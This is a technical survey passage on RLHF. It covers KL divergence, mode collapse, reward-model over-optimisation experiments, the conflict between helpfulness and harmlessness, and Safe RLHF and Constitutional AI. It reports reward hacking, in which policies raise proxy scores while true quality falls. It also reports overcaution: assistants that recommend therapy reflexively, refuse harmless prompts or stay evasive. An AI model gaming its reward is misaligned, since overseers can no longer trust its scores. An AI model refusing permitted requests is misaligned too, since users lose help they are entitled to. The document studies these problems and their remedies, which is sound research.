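Bai and colleagues gave the divergence for best-of-64 as log 64, about 4.2 nats, which is almost 1 nat above the bound of 3.17. Log 64 would be the exact divergence for choosing at random from the top 1/64 of all the responses the policy could write. Best-of-64 is less selective than that, because the best of 64 samples sometimes falls outside the top 1/64.

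The exact column shows that KL divergence is a poor measure of lost variety. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though B has practically disappeared. A policy that spreads its probability over many responses could have a much larger divergence and still produce varied text.

Reaching a large divergence through search alone is also impractical, though reinforcement learning is not limited in this way. Reaching 10 nats through search would take about 60,000 samples for each answer, and 100 nats would take more than 10^43.

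### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

Bai and colleagues found that, in all their runs, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy through much of training. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times as much KL divergence.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" explains why, for small changes to the starting policy, the gain in reward is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The starting policy has not been optimised for reward, so a small step in a good direction raises the reward in proportion to the size of the step. The KL divergence has its minimum, zero, at the starting policy, so it grows with the square of the step size.

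The two-response case shows where this works. Suppose A scores one point more than B, and the policy starts at 50% for each.

| Probability of A | Gain in reward | KL divergence | Square root | Gain ÷ square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.368 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

The last column stays almost constant for small changes and falls when the policy has little left to gain.

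Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of their training stayed in this small-change region. They suggested that training there might only concentrate the policy on things it could already do, not teach it new skills. But a straight line can also appear when the change is large. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the KL-regularised optimum gains exactly s × √(2 × D_KL) in average reward, however far it moves from the reference model. The changes in training were also not obviously small. At a divergence of 100 nats, a typical response is roughly e^100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, although over 128 tokens that averages less than one nat per token.

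They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward a policy can reach at a given divergence. This can't be true in general, because reward can rise much faster than the early trend when excellent responses are rare. Suppose the reference model produces a response with reward 1 only 1% of the time, and all other responses score 0. The line has a slope of 0.14 per unit of the square root of the divergence. A policy that always gives the good response gains 0.99 at a divergence of 4.6 nats, which is 0.46 per unit.

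If the lines for different model sizes are parallel, as they looked in these runs, developers could use a small training run to estimate the reward a large one would reach.

### Collapse with an accurate reward

When good answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between them. GX-Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this case by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start. Since the reward was accurate and the optimal policy would have kept the starting ratio, some of the collapse probably came from the training process.

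Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with an adjustable number for each outcome that sets its probability. Training raises the expected reward by plain gradient ascent, in steps so small that noise plays no part. The ratio between outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

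d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the policy's current average reward. Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its own probability, so of two equally good outcomes, the commoner one gains faster. Its lead then makes it gain faster still.

Working through their equation for two correct answers with reward 1 and a wrong answer with reward 0 gives these figures:

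| | Common correct answer | Rarer correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Later | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Later | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Later | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |

The two correct answers start at two to one and reach about 16 to one, although the reward never distinguishes between them.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable whenever expected reward is the objective, but their equation supports a narrower claim. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the wrong answer causes the drift, which slows as that answer disappears. The result also depends on the update rule. With the natural gradient, which measures steps by how much they change the probabilities, the log ratio of two answers' probabilities changes at the rate r_i − r_j, so answers with equal rewards keep their ratio.

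Adding a KL penalty also changes the objective, and the ideal policy then keeps the two-to-one ratio. Sinha and colleagues think such penalties only soften the collapse. This fits the experiment with 1s and 2s, where the penalties were weak.

They correct this by dividing each outcome's reward by how often the outcome occurs, which cancels the advantage of being common. The stable policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. They tested the correction on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. Group relative policy optimisation ended up going to the first destination nearly 100% of the time, while the corrected version kept visiting both.

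The remedy is harder to apply to open-ended dialogue. Sixteen long answers to one prompt will usually all be different, so each has a frequency of 1/16 and the remedy changes nothing unless developers first group answers by meaning. It also requires non-negative rewards, but scores from a reward model trained on comparisons have no natural zero. Sinha and colleagues add that the remedy does not work directly with PPO and its learned value model.

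GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. They pick a threshold for a good response and use the good response that the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every good response y then receives the reward

r(z) + β log[reference(z) / reference(y)]

The extra term exactly offsets a low starting probability, so the best policy makes all good responses equally likely. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many runs with this reward produced both numbers about equally often. But with a learned reward model, the term would also raise the probability of any rare bad response that the model mistakenly scored above the threshold.

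### Ideal optima and partly trained models

A formula for the best policy doesn't show how close a real training run gets to it. Suppose reward rose by 0.2 for each unit of the square root of KL divergence. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.001, the reward minus the penalty would keep rising until the divergence reached 10,000 nats. The 2022 runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so when Bai and colleagues stopped training probably limited their policies much more than the penalty did.

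Their policies were also far less concentrated than the theoretical optimum for that β, which would put almost all its probability on the top-scoring response. On the gender test, the policies' results resembled those of sampling at a lower temperature, about 0.6, though Bai and colleagues offer this only as a rough comparison. They also observed that the effective temperature tends to keep falling as training continues.

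In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found the same trend in controlled experiments. They used multiple-choice questions to train models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. In their RLHF runs, they calculated the exact expected reward over the listed answers, which removed sampling noise. The trained side became more dominant with more training steps and with a weaker KL penalty. The formula for the optimum predicts the effect of the penalty, but it doesn't include the number of training steps, so it can't predict how quickly a model will narrow.

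The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Dierking and colleagues found that their models became worse at taking the opposing side, even when explicitly prompted to. In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left the models' default answers mostly unchanged.

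## Experiments on over-optimising the reward model

A policy can raise its score by giving responses that people would prefer or responses that the reward model overrates. Training and search select for both equally, so they produce overrated responses along with good ones. *Over-optimisation* begins when the score keeps rising but people no longer judge the responses to be better. It is a form of reward hacking, and many researchers use the two terms interchangeably.

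*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem with three responses. The starting model gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the rare third response has this feature, with a value of 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest. A test on typical output would miss this, because the reward ranks the two common responses correctly. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β behaves as follows:

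| Penalty β | Share of the worst response | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the second response to the first. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the third, and quality falls while the reward keeps rising.

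### Checking with a second reward model

Asking people to judge the policy at many points in training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues began with a cheaper check. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against the first model and scored the responses with both. Both scores should rise if a policy really improves, but only the first model's score should rise if the policy exploits a peculiarity of that model.

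The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other reward model.

The researchers ran this test on policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model in one set of runs, and against a reward model of the policy's own size in the other. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the other half of the data. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Using a scoring model of that size may have biased the results somewhat towards this conclusion, since it probably shared more errors with a training model of its own size than with a small one.

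Errors shared by the two reward models also limit the main result. The two halves contained different comparisons, but in both, the same pool of workers compared responses from the same language models. If workers in both halves favoured responses with dead web links, both reward models could learn the same preference, and their scores would rise together as the policy invented more links. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Although a divergence between the scores is good evidence of over-optimisation, agreement is weak evidence against it, so it may have started before 150,000 samples.

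### Predicted and actual Elo scores

Bai and colleagues also saved snapshots of their policies during iterated online training and had crowdworkers compare them in conversation. They calculated each snapshot's actual Elo score from the workers' choices and its predicted Elo score from the reward model's scores. The policies improved, but by significantly less than predicted.

To find out why, the researchers calculated two further sets of scores between the prediction and the workers' verdict:

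- **Predicted Elo:** the reward model's average score for each snapshot's responses to held-out prompts.
- **Scores on the workers' conversations:** its average score for what the snapshots wrote when workers talked to them.
- **Wins on the workers' conversations:** Elo scores recalculated as if the reward model had made the workers' choices.
- **Actual Elo:** scores from the choices the workers made.

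Moving from held-out prompts to the workers' conversations accounted for a significant part of the gap. On a held-out prompt, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the workers' tests, the competing snapshots wrote every reply, so the conversations developed differently.

The researchers tried using wins instead of average scores, because differences in reward may not add up consistently on a single scale even if each difference is correct on its own. The results changed little.

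The remaining gap comes from conversations in which the reward model and the workers preferred different replies. A better reward model could reduce this part of the gap, although some of those disagreements will be workers' mistakes. To reduce the part due to changed conversations, developers would instead need training prompts closer to real use.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation from start to finish takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.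 They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the researchers fitted one curve for each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The first term, αd, is the gain that would continue if the proxy stayed equally reliable. The β term is the loss, which grows as the proxy becomes less reliable. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, where a small further step adds as much loss as gain, and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or best-of-148. The gain has disappeared by 16 nats. The reinforcement learning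 curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly afterwards.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Gao and colleagues link the constants to two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any rise in the proxy score reflects better quality. This kind of error makes the gains smaller but never turns them into losses. The gold score falls only if the proxy fails on responses unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

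Larger proxies did steadily better. In reinforcement learning, as the proxy grew, α stayed the same and β shrank. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but four passes over the same 2,000 did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

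One of their examples also shows the weakness of experiments of this kind, which measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one but leave out the errors of the large one and of the people who trained it. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though a person would probably prefer the sponge.

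Over-optimisation also occurs in direct methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted GPT-4's judgements of policies trained with these methods. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

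### How much optimisation a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A share p of them suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, no method can gain more than

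σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so optimising far beyond log(pM) nats adds risk with no possible gain. The limit rises very slowly with data. If p is 1%, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. Doubling the data justifies about 0.7 nats more divergence, which for best-of-n means doubling n. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can guide how fast to increase n as data grows, but not which value of n to start from.

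To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and, for each amount of training data, found the n that gave the highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 80% for a line in √M. The evidence for slow growth is therefore much clearer than the evidence for the exact formula. The slow growth persisted when random noise reversed a third of the labels. The researchers did not train any policies, and their simulation of reinforcement learning only reweighted responses that the original model had produced.

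### Limiting n

Best-of-n suffers from what auction theorists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and the highest-scoring response has probably been scored too high. Suppose a response's true quality equals its percentile on the reward model's scale, except in the top 5%, where the scores are wrong and true quality is zero.

| n | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Average true quality |
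|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

The reward model rates 95% of responses correctly, yet best-of-16 gives worse results than taking the first response. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who has found a peak therefore doesn't need to test other values of n.

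Their method, HedgeTune, finds the peak from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. The researchers tested it with small proxies and 12,600 responses to each prompt, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. Where the true reward peaked and then fell, tuning n recovered the peak. Some proxies were so poor that the best choice was to ignore them. The main practical difficulty is getting the true scores, which must come from people or a much more expensive model.

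Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that usually, but not always, picks the top response. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of responses, the tuned rule beat ordinary best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50. Part of that advantage would disappear if best-of-n could use a smaller n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the improvement over ordinary best-of-n as limited, probably because the divergence of best-of-n grows so slowly that it already acts like a penalty.

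A better reward model allows a larger n. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models with n up to 405 on 1,000 prompts. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave the highest scores to the responses it chose, but the gold model scored those responses lowest.

### Stronger KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Divergence stopped rising sooner, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and later experiments have produced conflicting results.

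*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning. It tested penalties from 0.001 to 0.1 and no penalty, and evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking in every case.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report a clear benefit from gradient regularization in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tuned each method separately and stopped each run early, so early stopping alone can't explain the difference. The table gives the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano, which also supplied the training preferences, preferred to reference answers.

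| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| With a KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| With a KL penalty and reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| With gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy, as DeepSeek did for R1. Gradient regularisation drops the KL penalty and penalises the squared size of the training gradient. This steers the policy away from regions where a small change would sharply alter the reward. Ackermann and colleagues reason that similar answers usually have similar quality, so a sharp peak in the reward is probably a mistake. The method does not protect against a broad mistake, such as a steady preference for longer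 answers, and the researchers warn that it could even lead a policy towards one.

Too strong a KL penalty can reduce accuracy. In an experiment with verifiable rewards, *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) raised the penalty to 0.3 and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the starting model's errors. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to end training. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies better than those trained with a KL penalty, including on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

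### Ensembles

If reward models make different errors, a response that one model scores too highly may get a lower score from the others. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose three models score a fluent but false answer at 2.0, 1.8 and −0.5. The mean is 1.1, the lowest score is −0.5, and the mean minus half the variance is about 0.5. All three results are lower than the first model's score. If the scores are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, none of the rules helps much, because all three models score the answer too highly.

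*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best possible as the ensemble grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Any bias the models share remains, and a larger ensemble reproduces it more exactly.

In practice, ensemble members share some errors, partly because developers often fine-tune them all from one pretrained model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust when their members are pretrained separately than when they differ only in fine-tuning, but that all members still share some failures. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Separate pretraining is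 expensive, and it cannot remove errors that come from the comparisons.

### Fresh comparisons

Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses trains the reward model on the answers that exploit it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single round. Four rounds would add 1.39βd, and two rounds would add half that. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

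In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and finished by training the policy for 6,000 steps of PPO. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation always remained.

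Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than training it on only the latest batch or on a constant-size sample from all batches. With small proxy reward models, averaging the scores of successive models was not significantly better than using the newest one, but with larger proxies it worked almost as well as training on all the comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting each round from the supervised fine-tuned policy, much as Bai and colleagues had started from their context-distilled model. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, although the reward model had improved. The earlier training had narrowed the policy's range of responses so much that it rarely produced better ones to reinforce.

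Fresh data also helps only briefly if the reward model learns little from it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a scalar reward model to match an expert model's scores. Each update restored agreement between the two, but the policy over-optimised the new version within 200 steps. When the reward model also learned from the expert's written feedback, the policy could train against it for significantly longer without over-optimising it.

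## Experiments on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness

When a single reward represents two goals, a policy can over-optimise one and neglect the other. An assistant that refuses every request is harmless but useless, while one that complies with every request will sometimes help people do harm. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict in their reward models and also observed it in their policies.

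### Training on different mixtures

The researchers trained reward models on eleven mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each, ranging from 100% helpfulness comparisons to 100% harmlessness comparisons in steps of 10%. A model trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other.

A model that scores below 50% has learned a preference that is systematically wrong on the test. In the helpfulness data, the better response usually does what the user asked. In the harmlessness data, the user is usually asking for something harmful, so the more compliant response tends to be worse. A reward model needs both kinds of data to learn when compliance is right and when it is wrong.

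Models trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data learned both, and larger models did so more easily. The larger models' average accuracy on the two tests changed little across the middle mixtures and fell steeply only when the data was almost all of one kind. Small models had a more distinct best mixture, and their accuracy fell gradually on either side of it.

A second experiment changed how much each kind of comparison counted in training:

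loss = helpfulness loss + w × harmlessness loss

Raising w from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 points for the 13-million-parameter model, but by only 1.5 points for the 52-billion-parameter model. Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model may first identify the kind of request and then apply the matching standard. Larger models may be better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

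Training a reward model on two tasks at once does not always make it worse at either. When the researchers mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

### Why early policies recommended therapy

Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores were at the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary.

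Refusal is easy to learn, since a policy can probably score well on a harmful request just by recognising it and replying with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness improves more slowly because almost every request takes a different skill.

The models could also learn little beyond refusal from the data. Red-teaming workers had steered each conversation towards more harmful replies, so after the first turn the data contained no sophisticated answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to act like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. The models could not have learned this from more data of the same kind, which only had examples of what to avoid.

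They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. In early trials, some workers made mistakes because they were confused by having to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one.

Later experiments found that refusals also spread to harmless prompts during supervised fine-tuning. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned small open models to refuse toxic prompts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. In a smaller model, the chance of refusing a normal prompt reached about 10% during the early and middle phases of training. According to the paper, this happens because training on one prompt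 also changes the response to any prompt that the model represents similarly.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless wording that appears in harmful training prompts. If many of those prompts ask how to kill someone, for example, a model might also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each safety response into a statement of refusal and the reasons for it, and finds that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. Over-refusal can therefore arise even when every training label is correct. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) says existing remedies do little to explain the problem.

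### Neurons inside reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict inside reward models. They trained six language models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, as reward models on the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness data, and both together. They ran each combination three times, which produced 54 reward models.

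The table shows how often each kind of reward model preferred the right response in four public tests. Guessing would give 50%.

| Right response | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Refuse an unsafe request (XSTest) | 11.5% | 98.7% | 86.1% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds alarming (XSTest) | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |

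The models trained for a single goal fail in the same way as the 2022 models. On every test, the models trained for both goals do much better than the model trained only for the goal not being tested, but they still rank the wrong response higher for most dangerous requests.

In SmolLM2, one of the two model families, mixing reduced accuracy less in larger models. On held-out HH-RLHF comparisons, mixed models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters were about 6, 4 and 1 points less accurate than the corresponding single-goal models. This trend agrees with the 2022 results. The GPT-2 family showed no such trend, and its largest model lost the most accuracy.

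A *neuron* is a single unit in the network that is more active on some texts than on others. Tanwar and Atanasova selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpfulness data and on harmlessness data, then removed each set by setting its activations to zero. Removing the harmlessness neurons from the harmlessness models lowered harmlessness scores by about 12 points and slightly improved helpfulness. Removing the helpfulness neurons from the helpfulness models lowered helpfulness scores by 7 points and raised harmlessness scores by about 5. The researchers conclude that each set of neurons supports one goal and suppresses the other.

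The detailed results also fit a simpler explanation, that removing the harmlessness neurons just made the harmlessness models' choices more random. After the removal, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on the XSTest test for refusing and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on the one for answering. Both figures moved towards 50%, as this explanation predicts.

The evidence from shared neurons is stronger. About half of the neurons selected for either goal belonged to both sets, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random from the same layers. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Removing the neurons specific to one goal lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

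Tanwar and Atanasova then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-goal model into the mixed model. They scored the result +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tests, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the two kinds of training apparently gave the same neurons incompatible uses. On helpfulness tests, the average was −0.04, too close to zero to show much. All the models learned from HH-RLHF, so the clash could come from the goals themselves or from the way Anthropic collected that dataset.

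### One request under three kinds of reward

Between 2022 and 2023, developers tried several ways of combining helpfulness and harmlessness. An example from Anthropic's later work illustrates how these methods differ. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the policy could give working instructions, refuse flatly, or explain that this is an illegal invasion of privacy and suggest asking the neighbour for access. The table gives invented scores for each response.

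| Response | Mixed reward model | Safety model | Helpfulness model | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3 | 2 |
| Flat refusal | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.10 | −1 | −2 |
| Explanation and alternative | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | −1 |

In early 2022, Anthropic trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the model gave each response one score. Here the flat refusal scores highest, so the policy learns to refuse flatly. To change this, developers have to adjust the data or the weights and retrain the reward model.

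Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. The safety score became the reward if the prompt was tagged as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled the result for PPO.

With a safety tag on the wifi request, helpfulness doesn't affect the rewards. The instructions get 0.05, the flat refusal 0.98 and the explanation 0.93, so the refusal wins. Without the tag, the instructions still get 0.05 because they fall below the threshold, but the refusal and the explanation get their helpfulness scores of 0.10 and 0.60, so the explanation wins. The tag also matters because the threshold alone would miss many unsafe responses. On Meta's test data, it caught only 55% of them, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

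Meta argued for two models because a single model would have to tell adversarial prompts from safe ones as well as judge the responses. Its results only partly support this. The safety model was right on 64.5% of safety comparisons and 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, while the helpfulness model was right on 62.8% and 63.2% respectively, making it nearly as good on safety as the safety model. The helpfulness model's training data included safety comparisons, so it was a mixed model in practice. Helpfulness comparisons also made up 10% of the safety model's data, which particularly helped it choose between two safe responses.

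**Reward under a limit on harm.** *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm. People ranked responses on each quality separately and labelled every response as safe or harmful across 14 categories. The labels give the cost score a meaningful zero, which the comparisons in HH-RLHF don't provide. A positive cost means a response is harmful, and a negative cost means it is safe.

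The researchers first wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. They settled for a limit on the average:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit into an adjustable penalty. With μ as the size of the penalty, training seeks

min over policies, max over μ ≥ 0, of [−average reward + μ × (average cost + d)]

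In practice, training alternates between updating the policy to raise reward − μ × cost and adjusting μ. It raises μ if the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers μ if the policy is safely within it.

For the wifi request, the instructions score 3 − 2μ, the flat refusal −1 + 2μ, and the explanation 1 + μ. The instructions score highest when the penalty μ is below 0.67, the explanation when it is between 0.67 and 2, and the flat refusal when it is above 2. The assistant therefore becomes harmful if the penalty is too small and evasive if it is too large.

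The example also shows that a limit on the average cost can allow harmful responses. If this were the only request and d were 0, the best policy would give the instructions a third of the time and the explanation otherwise. The safe responses would offset the harmful ones, making the average cost exactly zero. With d = 1, the best policy would always give the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability.

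Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open assistant, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. The share of responses to their test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human comparisons also put the final model ahead of Alpaca on both helpfulness, by 364 Elo points, and harmlessness, by 238.

The experiments also compared the Lagrangian method's adjustable penalty, μ, with seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very small and very large fixed penalties improved one goal at the other's expense, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable penalty. Once μ settles, the objective is the same as with a fixed penalty of that size, so the advantage probably comes from finding a suitable value and from changing it as the policy becomes safer.

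### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic reported that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request. They attributed this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Their new method replaced human labels for harm with a "constitution" of roughly ten principles written by people, which a language model applied in two stages.

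In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts from earlier red-teaming. When asked for help hacking into wifi, it recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer. The critique noted the invasion of privacy, and the revision advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble. The researchers repeated this process several times with randomly chosen principles, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

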